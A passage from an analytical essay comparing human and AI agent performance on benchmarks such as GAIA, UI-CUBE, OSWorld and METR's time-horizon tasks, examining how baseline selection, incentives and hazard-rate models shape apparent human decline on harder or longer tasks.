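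Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions for the agents. The original test allowed $30 of computing per project. The newer runs allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and gave agents up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

Neither test can show whether experts do worse on harder tasks. Suppose an independent examiner could mark every piece of work out of 100, and consider three possibilities:

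| | Expert's mark, simple to complex tasks | AI's mark, simple to complex tasks | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hold steady | 90 to 90 | 80 to 60 | 10 to 30 |
| Experts decline | 90 to 75 | 80 to 45 | 10 to 30 |
| Experts improve | 75 to 90 | 65 to 60 | 10 to 30 |

Graders who only choose the better piece of work respond to the lead, so the results would look the same in all three cases.

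*GDPval* and the *Remote Labor Index* report different results on longer tasks. In *GDPval*, models did best on tasks that take an expert under two hours and steadily worse as the time increased. In the *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success was flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. It attributes this to the mix of work. Models often fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. That is plausible, but if the freelancers' own work was weaker on long projects, models would have had an easier standard to meet there, which would also help keep their success rate flat.

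The way researchers choose the human work also removes failures. Mazeika and colleagues collected 550 projects and kept 240 after several rounds of review, in which they checked the briefs, the files and the freelancers' work. A freelancer who abandoned a 60-hour project had nothing to sell them, so that failure never entered the collection. Every remaining project comes with human work that counts as successful, so the human success rate is 100% at every project length by construction. The test's other main measure is Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess, and the researchers set the human rating at 1,000.

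OpenAI made a similar assumption when it estimated how much time AI could save. In one scenario, an expert has the model try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the expert's own working time and w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the expert's. For GPT-5, this comes to about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for the expert alone. The last term assumes that the expert's version is always acceptable. *GDPval* acknowledges that the calculation ignores the possibility that the human's work is also unsatisfactory. Its data could not have supplied that probability, since no one graded the experts' work except against a model's.

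### Hours without scores

A recorded working time gives even less information about success. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, contains 134 tasks in areas such as scientific research, software, mathematics and office work. Agents get at least 12 hours on each task, and the researchers track how the agents' scores improve. The only human figure is the time experts needed, which averages 57.2 hours per task and reaches 320. The paper calls these hours recorded in one place and estimated in another. For the 19 office tasks, in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, it gives a rougher figure of about three full days for a professional with at least three years' experience.

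The time experts take on a task doesn't show how many of them succeed at it. Suppose one task takes experts 20 hours and another takes 100. Nine in ten experts might succeed at both, or nine in ten at the shorter task and only four in ten at the longer one. The hours would be the same either way, particularly if the testers timed only people who finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times people while they attempt its tasks, so it can also count failures.

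Human success would also be hard to define for many of the *EdgeBench* tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that no current agent could max out, and many of these have no known best answer. On a scheduling problem, for example, people might keep improving their score for weeks. To report a success rate for experts, the testers would have to choose a passing score, and setting a stricter one for longer tasks would make experts seem to decline.

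Reported hours can also be inaccurate, and even accurate hours measure a job's length rather than its complexity. *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index rely on professionals' own accounts of how long a job took. OpenAI had other experts in the same occupation check the times and correct errors, but acknowledges that people may still have over- or underestimated their time.

### What gets reported

Readers can allow for these choices only if researchers describe them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 existing baselines. They concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly, even though developers often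 use them to claim "super-human" performance.

Of the 49 reports with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 did not state how many people took part, and only one gave the screen resolution, which affects what people can see. *HumanVQA* stresses that this is a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been careful, but readers cannot tell from the reports.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. For a human baseline, the standard asks:

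- who the participants were and how the testers recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the testers elicited their performance, meaning the conditions and incentives under which people worked

If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would not be suitable or feasible and offer another point of comparison. Separate items cover who the human graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed.

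Most of this would also apply to office tasks. Workspace-Bench, for instance, gives the number of experts and their overall score but not how long they worked or which AI tools they used. McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a weak baseline can meet it if the report describes the baseline fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading AI models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps. It recommends that developers publish example questions and describe in detail how they elicited performance, two areas where the whole industry was weak.

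## Does human success hold steady on harder tasks in other tests?

Human success usually does not hold steady on harder tasks, though few tests report it at more than one level of difficulty. In two that do, GAIA and WorkArena++, human scores are flat or nearly flat. In others, they fall by more than 30 points.

### Two tests in which people barely declined

GAIA has 466 questions with short factual answers, which people find by searching the web, reading files or doing calculations. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) sorted the questions in *GAIA* into three levels, mainly by how many steps and tools the question writers needed to answer them. Level 1 questions generally take up to five steps and at most one tool, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions any number of either. The boundaries are loose, and the writer of one Level 1 question, which asks how many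 people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, recorded eight steps. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks who in the smaller-looking astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was.

The human scores come from paid annotators in the United States, most with a university degree, who answered questions that other people had written.

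| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| People's average time | 6.8 min | 10.5 min | 17.7 min |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

People's success rate fell only 6.6 points from Level 1 to Level 3, but their error rate doubled, from 6.1% to 12.7%. The harder questions mostly slowed them down, taking 2.6 times as long to answer.

The human score also leaves out many of the questions that people attempted. Two new annotators answered each of 623 draft questions. A draft counted as valid if both agreed with its writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Every valid question therefore had at least one right answer out of two, so the human score could not have fallen below 50% at any level. At Level 1, 75% of the drafts were valid, compared with 47% at Level 3. Many of the rejected drafts were presumably ambiguous and needed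 to be dropped or repaired, but the same rule would also exclude a clear question that both annotators got wrong.

GPT-4's scores are out of date. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions, and that model is also more than a year old.

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) tests office workflows in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for tasks such as ordering equipment and assigning support requests. Level 1 is an older set of single actions, such as filling in a form. Levels 2 and 3 present the same 341 workflows in two ways. At Level 2, the worker receives the steps in a message. At Level 3, the worker receives a ticket and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base. To remove duplicate expenses, for example, a Level 2 worker reads which list to open, how to filter it and what to delete, while a Level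 3 worker first has to find the company's rules on expenses.

Fifteen unpaid volunteers attempted 49 tasks at each of the two higher levels, Levels 2 and 3. Eleven had worked for ServiceNow at some point, some in jobs that did not involve the product, and 47% of the group had never used it. They watched a 15-minute presentation and explored the software for another 15 minutes. They completed 46 of the 49 tasks (93.9%) at each level. GPT-4o completed one of the same tasks at Level 2 and none at Level 3.

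Human success changes less here than in any of the other tests, but the test covers a narrow range of difficulty. The workflows are the same at both levels, so only finding and remembering the instructions gets harder. With 49 tasks per level, chance could also hide a real decline of several points. Nobody measured people at Level 1, where GPT-4o scored 42.7%, so there is no human result to compare with the steep part of GPT-4o's decline. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the test as one in which GPT-4o collapsed from Level 1 onwards while people "maintained 93.9% success".

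The volunteers had some help as well. A panel on the screen showed whether the task was complete, so anyone who had missed a step could keep going. They could take any number of actions, whereas the agents had to stop after 50. Several volunteers forgot to save a ticket after marking it closed, a step that matters at Level 3. The organisers reminded everyone to do it, and the mistake did not recur. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the reminder cannot explain the gap with the AI models, which failed long before reaching that step. It could partly explain why human success held steady, because without it people might have failed more of the Level 3 tasks.

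### People who did not know the software

On UI-CUBE, a test from the automation company UiPath, success among people who had never used the applications fell steeply from simple to complex tasks. The 136 simple tasks each involve one kind of control, such as picking a date or choosing from a menu. The 90 complex tasks include copying data between sources and working in imitations of business software such as Salesforce and SAP. The designers set the two tiers by type of task, before seeing any results. Cristescu and colleagues do not state how many people took part or how much time they had.

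| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |

The 61.2% is an unweighted average over seven groups of complex tasks. One group, a project board on which people moved and edited tickets, has a human score of 100%, and the paper's detailed table lists it with the simple tasks. Without it, the average is 54.7%. Weighting each group by its number of tasks gives about 58%. People needed fewer than four steps on the average project-board task, so that group seems to count as complex mainly because it imitates a business application.

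Among the other six groups, the number of steps made little difference. People scored 62.5% on the human-resources tasks, which took 14 steps on average, and 50% on the business-process tasks, which took 75. These groups are small, but most of the decline seems to happen when people first move to unfamiliar, multi-step work.

The researchers give four reasons for people's failures: complicated instructions, long sequences in which one mistake spoiled the result, unfamiliar software, and having to type some answers by hand in JSON, a strict format for exchanging data between programs. Typing JSON has little to do with office skill. An accountant who found the right total but left out a bracket would fail. The researchers call 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems, but it is the score of first-time users, so it doesn't set an upper limit for AI systems or for people, who could do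 better after a week of practice.

*OSWorld* (2024), the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, also reports a large drop in human success. It groups its desktop tasks by how long people take to do them. People completed 84.9% of the tasks that take under a minute, 81.1% of those that take one to three minutes and 49.6% of the longer ones. GPT-4V scored 16.8%, 13.1% and 4.6% on the same groups. The paper describes the human decline as slight, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 35 points. Grouping by human time does bias the result toward a decline, because tasks that confuse people also take them longer.

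Whether people or agents declined more in these two tests depends on the measure. The table below compares the first and last tiers in three ways. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a score of 80% means odds of four to one.

| | Points lost | Share of the starting score lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-CUBE, people | 37 | 37% | 30 |
| UI-CUBE, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 65 | 77% | 23 |
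| OSWorld, people | 35 | 42% | 6 |
| OSWorld, GPT-4V | 12 | 73% | 4 |

Agents lost a larger share of their score in both tests. In points, people lost more in OSWorld, because GPT-4V's score was already very low on the simpler tasks. Measured by the odds of success, people declined slightly more in both tests. When success is near 100%, a few extra errors on simple tasks would change the odds a lot, so the last column does not prove that complexity hurts people more. But it weakens the UI-CUBE paper's argument that the falling ratio of agents' scores to people's reveals fundamental limits in how agents are built.

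In *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a human participant rated each task from easy to hard after attempting it, without learning whether the attempt had succeeded. The participant succeeded less often on tasks rated harder, with correlations between rating and success of −0.72 for Windows system settings and −0.97 for a media player. But success rates were highest for spreadsheets and Windows utilities, the two kinds of task that took the most steps. A task with many steps in a familiar program can be easier than one with a few steps in an obscure menu.

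### Short time limits and scattered sources

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tests reading instead of software use. Its 503 four-option multiple-choice questions are about texts of between 8,000 and 2 million words. The 24 human reviewers, chosen by field and year of study, could search within the files and could answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. They got 53.7% right overall, compared with 57.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the time.

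Humans scored 100% on Easy questions and 25.1% on Hard ones, which is what guessing would give. This contrast comes from how the questions were labeled. A question was Hard if at least two of three AI models answered it wrongly and the reviewer could not solve it within ten minutes. All the others were Easy. The human scores come from the same reviewers' attempts, so the difficulty labels partly depend on whether people solved the questions. Under the stated rule, a question that two models got right and the reviewer got wrong would still be Easy. Since humans scored perfectly on all 192 Easy questions, either no such question existed or the reviewer's result settled the label in practice. o1-preview's scores were much closer together, at 66.8% on Easy questions and 52.1% on Hard ones, but this does not show that the model copes with difficulty better than people do.

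Dividing the questions by text length is fairer, and the reviewers' scores don't steadily decline as texts get longer. They scored 47.2% on texts under 32,000 words, 59.1% on those up to 128,000 and 53.7% on longer ones. The mix of subjects changes with length, which may hide an effect of length itself.

Dividing the questions by number of documents bears more directly on multi-file tasks. The reviewers scored 55% when the answer lay in one document and 36% when they had to combine several, even though the multi-document texts were shorter (a median of 34,000 words instead of 51,000). The AI models lost much less:

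| | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 55% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.6% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 41.7% | 42.4% |

If people have an inherent ability to see how files relate, as Tang and colleagues suggest, it did not help these reviewers. But they may not have tried very hard. They spent a median of 6.1 minutes on multi-document questions, compared with 8.9 on the others, and received a flat 25 yuan (about $3.50) per question. On multi-document questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 22% for both academic papers and government reports but rose from 53% to 64% for legal documents, which had only 14 such questions. So the result shows how people handle several sources in a hurry, and a lawyer preparing a case would probably do much better.

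OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) gave people more time, but they still failed on most questions. The questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web, and the question writers aimed for ones that another person could not solve within ten minutes. People attempted 1,255 of them without AI help and could give up after two hours. They gave up on 70.8%. The answers they did give matched the reference 86.4% of the time, so they correctly answered about 25% of all the questions. BrowseComp has no difficulty tiers, but like GAIA, on which people score 92%, it asks for short facts that people must track down. The main difference is that GAIA's questions were meant to be simple for people, if tedious, while BrowseComp's were meant to be too hard for a quick search.

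### Spreadsheets and audits

Raymond Panko, an information systems researcher, collected audits of working spreadsheets in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, revised in 2008). Auditors found errors in nearly nine out of ten spreadsheets, even though the people who build them make mistakes in no more than a few percent of cells.

Both findings can be true because errors accumulate. If each cell has the same chance e of containing an error, and errors are independent, the chance that a spreadsheet with n cells contains at least one is

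1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1% per cell, the chance of at least one error is 18% for 20 cells, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. An expert who made half as many errors would still get something wrong in 92% of 500-cell spreadsheets. Real errors are not fully independent, since one wrong assumption can spoil a whole column, and people catch some of their mistakes. Even so, as with rubrics and whole tasks, a worker whose accuracy per cell stays the same will produce a smaller share of flawless spreadsheets as the spreadsheets get larger.

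Researchers have studied whether experience matters more in some audit tasks than in others, which is a different question from whether success holds steady on harder tasks. In *An Examination of the Effects of Experience and Task Complexity on Audit Judgments* (1987), Mohammad Abdolmohammadi and Arnold Wright compared more and less experienced auditors on structured, semi-structured and unstructured tasks. They argued that some earlier studies that had found little benefit from experience had neglected task complexity. When they took complexity into account, the two groups' judgments differed significantly.

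This makes it plausible that experts hold up better than novices on complex work, and that a test using only routine tasks would miss the difference. But it does not show that experts succeed as often on complex tasks as on routine ones. A difference between two groups' judgments does not establish how often either group is right, and many audit questions have no agreed answer to score against.

### Tests from 2026

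The closest recent counterpart to Workspace-Bench is *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu. Twenty junior office workers completed 100 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and presentations, without help from language models. The tasks took 2.3 hours on average, and at least two people attempted each one. The human baseline, which uses the best submission for each task, scored 27.8 out of 100, compared with 17.9 for GLM-5.2, the best of five AI models.

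Both people and AI models scored lower on tasks that take humans longer. The researchers describe the decline as particularly pronounced for the models, but their summary figures suggest a smaller gap between models and people. They also report a score that weights each task by its hours. If that score is the average of each task's score multiplied by its hours, dividing it by the average task length converts it to the original scale. On that assumption, people's score drops from 27.8 to 23.4 (16%), and the five models' scores drop by between 4% and 28%. Two of the models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7-Plus, drop no more than people do.

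The very low human scores come partly from strict grading. A program checks each file and gives it a zero if it fails any basic usability check. On 29% of the tasks, even the better human submission got zero, although a senior expert had checked each person's work and sent back anything inadequate. The workers also had a reason to rush, because the fastest quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base salary.

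*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iPhones, Android phones and the web. Twelve of the tasks combined a computer with a phone. The human participants had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before.

| | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
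| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iPhone | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Computer and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of all seven groups | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

People scored between 72.6% and 83.3% in every group, while the agents' scores varied widely. Platforms are not levels of difficulty, so this doesn't show how people do on harder tasks, though it resembles the pattern in Workspace-Bench. The designers compared how many steps a person would need on each platform and revised tasks to reduce large differences, so they were aiming for similar human difficulty throughout. The tasks that combine two devices come closer to a test of complexity, but there are only 12. People and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed ten of them, and the sample is too small to distinguish them from each other or from their own averages.

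Other recent tests cover only the AI side of the comparison. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) assigned difficulty tiers to 555 tasks in business software and ran 16 AI systems on them. All 16 did worse on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4.1 Nano fell 27.4 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only 5.4 and still completed 79.1% of the Hard tasks. Claude's decline was smaller than the one people showed on GAIA, and it did much better than GPT-4o had in ServiceNow two years earlier, though the tasks were different.

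*OSWorld 2.0* estimates how hard a task is for people from how long it takes them. A task counts as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the partial credit on average. This was true of 76.3% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours and 44.4% of those that take under half an hour. As with EdgeBench, the times don't show how often people succeed.

### Which features go with a flat line?

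The tests with the flattest human scores differ from the others in several ways at once.

| Test | Change in human score | Preparation | Time | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena++ | None | Half an hour of training | No limit on actions | A script could complete each one |
| GAIA | −6.6 points | No specialist knowledge needed | 17.7 minutes on average at Level 3 | At least one of two new people had answered correctly |
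| UI-CUBE | −36.7 points | New to the applications | Not stated | No screening by human success described |
| LongBench v2 | −74.9 points | Reviewers chosen by field of study | Could give up after 15 minutes | Questions that people solved within three minutes went back for revision |

Familiarity with the software probably helps, but people may not need much of it. Nearly half of the volunteers in WorkArena++ were using the software for the first time. If they did their share of the 98 tasks and caused all six failures, they still succeeded about 87% of the time. Half an hour of practice may explain why they did better than the newcomers in UI-CUBE. The screen that showed when a task was complete may have mattered as much, since people who missed a step could go back and finish it.

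Time also matters. People on GAIA kept their scores up by spending longer on harder questions, while the reviewers in LongBench v2 spent less time on multi-document questions and got more of them wrong. But extra time doesn't always help, since two hours were not enough for people to solve most BrowseComp questions. The choice of tasks is therefore the hardest factor to discount, because GAIA's human score excludes questions that neither checker answered correctly, whereas BrowseComp kept questions that people gave up on.

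No test in this group changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so their separate effects are unknown. The Workspace-Bench experts had fairly generous conditions compared with the other tests. They could use AI agents, some may already have known the folders, and the paper mentions no time limit.

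## Do people and agents fail at different rates as tasks get longer?

People and agents both fail more often on longer tasks, but on one large collection of software tasks, people's success fell more slowly than agents' did. METR had professionals and AI agents attempt the same tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and slightly more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The 12-hour rate is far higher than it would be if every extra minute carried the same risk of failure.

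### METR's human attempts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that range from one minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing stock trades, with the goal of making it 30 times faster. Seven more tasks come from RE-Bench and are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. The remaining 66 are single steps of up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.

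METR's own staff did the short tasks. For the longer ones, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked on the same platform as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. People worked on HCAST without AI tools but could use them on RE-Bench.

The staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%), partly because METR dropped any draft task that more than one of them failed. The hired professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%). An appendix counts the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, or 62%. The 51% figure may count all the RE-Bench attempts as failures, since people there had no target score and did as well as they could in eight hours. METR later set the RE-Bench pass mark for agents at the average human score, which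 roughly half of those people would have missed.

The way METR paid people probably made the human results worse. METR offered bonuses for completing a task and for doing it faster than others, so someone who got stuck could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on. It also paid for at most eight hours per task, which may have discouraged people from finishing the longest ones. Kwa and colleagues think a substantial share of the human failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, including boredom, interruptions and a lack of the right expertise.

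METR rated a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts and ignoring the failures. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give two hours.) This can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people would need 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the slowest gives up. The recorded length is then 5.7 hours instead of 8. The distortion is greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

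### The 50% time horizon

A group's or a system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it for each agent by fitting the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can keep working. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

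The same method gave OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes, longer than the human participants' horizon of about 90 minutes. Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because they consider the human figure artificially low. Participants had an incentive to give up, and the researchers would otherwise have expected a human horizon of around eight hours, the time they were paying for.

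### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, looked at the shape of these curves instead of their midpoints. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate: its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, stays the same. (The minutes are those a person would need.) This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps, each with its own small risk, and one failed step ruined the result. Success then halves at regular intervals, like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance:

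S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which is also the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's work.

Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. Across the agents, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two.

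A constant hazard rate did not fit people. If they succeed at 50% of 1.5-hour tasks, it implies success rates of 25% at 3 hours, 6.25% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's article gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours. The correct figures strengthen his point, since people succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours.

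### Hazard rates that fall

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rate change over the course of a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Each time a worker gets twice as far into the task, the rate drops by 24% if k is 0.6 and by 35% if k is 0.37.

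Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37 for people and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for AI models. The table shows how this difference affects success rates when people and models have the same 50% horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Task length | k = 0.37 (people) | k = 0.6 (many AI models) | k = 1 (constant hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 minutes | 78% | 88% | 96% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 35% | 25% |
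| 6 hours | 31% | 20% | 6% |
| 12 hours | 22% | 9% | 0.4% |

A low k raises success on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. At 12 hours, people would succeed more than twice as often as an agent with the same horizon, but at 5.6 minutes their success rate would be ten points lower. The fitted human line is flat partly because people fail often on fairly short tasks.

Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He also noted that k had barely changed as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but their curves still differed in shape from the human one.

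Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low, human-like k would produce this pattern, so Ord expected to find one, but the model's k was close to those of other agents. He suspects that there is too little data on any one model to estimate k reliably.

The curves are especially uncertain at their ends. METR's own formula fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two are similar overall, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he accepts that the data cannot show which is right. Taken literally, a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours would mean that people reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, so the human curve is not reliable for tasks that short.

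### Better at recovering, or a mix of abilities?

The obvious explanation for the slower human decline is that people catch and fix their mistakes. A programmer who misreads a file format may notice later, when the totals look wrong, and correct the error. If so, a task can still succeed after an early error, and success rates fall less as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in 2025 and thought it could point to a notable inefficiency in current AI.

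But METR pooled people of different ability, which can flatten the curve even if nobody corrects their mistakes. Suppose each person has a constant hazard rate, with a half-life of 30 minutes for half of them and 8 hours for the other half.

| | Success at 1.5 hours | Success at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 12.5% | Almost 0% |
| Stronger half | 88% | 35% |
| Everyone together | 50% | 18% |

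The pool's scores are close to METR's human results, though nobody in it recovers from a mistake and each person is as likely to fail in the tenth hour as in the first. The pool's hazard rate appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the stronger half.

Fitting a separate curve to each AI model avoids this problem but leaves a similar one. As Ord pointed out, some tasks are harder than others per minute of work, and averaging over them also flattens a curve. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest this effect is large. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours (around its 50% horizon), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of success depended only on length, it would be fairly close to 50% on all of these tasks, and six attempts at a task (METR's usual number) would all have the same result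 less than a tenth of the time.

The human curve averages over different people as well as different tasks, while an agent's curve averages only over tasks. This extra averaging would tend to give people a lower k even if individual people and agents failed in the same way, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown. METR could find out by having the same people attempt many tasks of different lengths and fitting a separate curve to each person. Its recordings could also help, since they should show how often people made a mistake and later fixed it.

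### Limits of the data

Hamilton and Ord inferred the hazard rates by comparing tasks of different lengths, using METR data that show whether each attempt succeeded but not when it failed. This treats a 12-hour task as if it were a one-hour task with 11 more hours of similar work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks barely became harder for AI as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. An agent's curve may therefore be flat in places because of which tasks METR happened to include.

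METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would raise the human success rate on long tasks. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, could not test for this and asked METR for the data. The same analysis found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the failures suggest that the tasks take people longer than METR assumed. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

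Results also depend on how well people know the material. Kwa and colleagues had outside professionals fix problems in METR's own code, and the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outsider 93. A curve of human success by task length could look quite different if it were based on maintainers. The Workspace-Bench experts may have been closer to maintainers than to outsiders in how well they knew the material, if some of them had helped build the tasks.

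### The newest models

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described METR's task collection as nearly used up. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had few very long tasks, and their lengths were more often guessed than measured. METR warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

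With horizons this long, the difference in slope matters less. If people had the 8-hour horizon that METR originally expected and a k of 0.37, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 would do better than them on tasks shorter than about 23 hours and worse on longer ones. With the 1.5-hour horizon that METR actually measured, people would not overtake the agent until about 340 hours, where both would almost always fail. These figures are rough because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is so uncertain and its k may be different, but they show that people can have the flatter line and still do worse on most of the tasks in METR's collection.

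*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Office work combines tasks with verifiable answers, such as totalling a budget, with tasks that also take judgment, such as making a workable plan for the second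 half of the year, so METR's software results may overstate how well agents cope with long office tasks.

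## Could a flat expert score come from the way it was measured?

Testers can get a flat expert score even if experts don't cope well with complexity, by leaving out tasks that people fail, giving people unlimited time or AI tools, labelling tasks by what agents find hard, or using too few tasks to detect a decline. A percentage scale can also make a real decline look small. Each explanation leads to different predictions, and the published results already count against some of them.

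### Tasks that someone has already done

The annotator who wrote each *Workspace-Bench* task also produced a reference output for it, so a task that nobody could do would not have entered the test. This kind of selection should lead to high human scores at every difficulty level. It should also make scores fall less as tasks get harder, because testers will discard a larger share of the hard drafts than of the easy ones.

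How much it flattens the line depends on the rule. GAIA, roughly speaking, kept a question if at least one of two new people had answered it correctly. Suppose each checker has the same chance p of solving any draft at a given level, the checkers work independently, and the testers report those same attempts as the human score. The average score on the surviving tasks is then

1 / (2 − p)

If people solve 90% of the easy drafts and 60% of the hard ones, the reported scores are 91% and 71%, so a real decline of 30 points is reported as 20.

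Workspace-Bench had a weaker rule. Other experts cross-checked the tasks, reference outputs and rubrics, but Tang and colleagues don't describe dropping tasks that a newcomer had failed. The 20 experts still missed about 19% of the rubrics.

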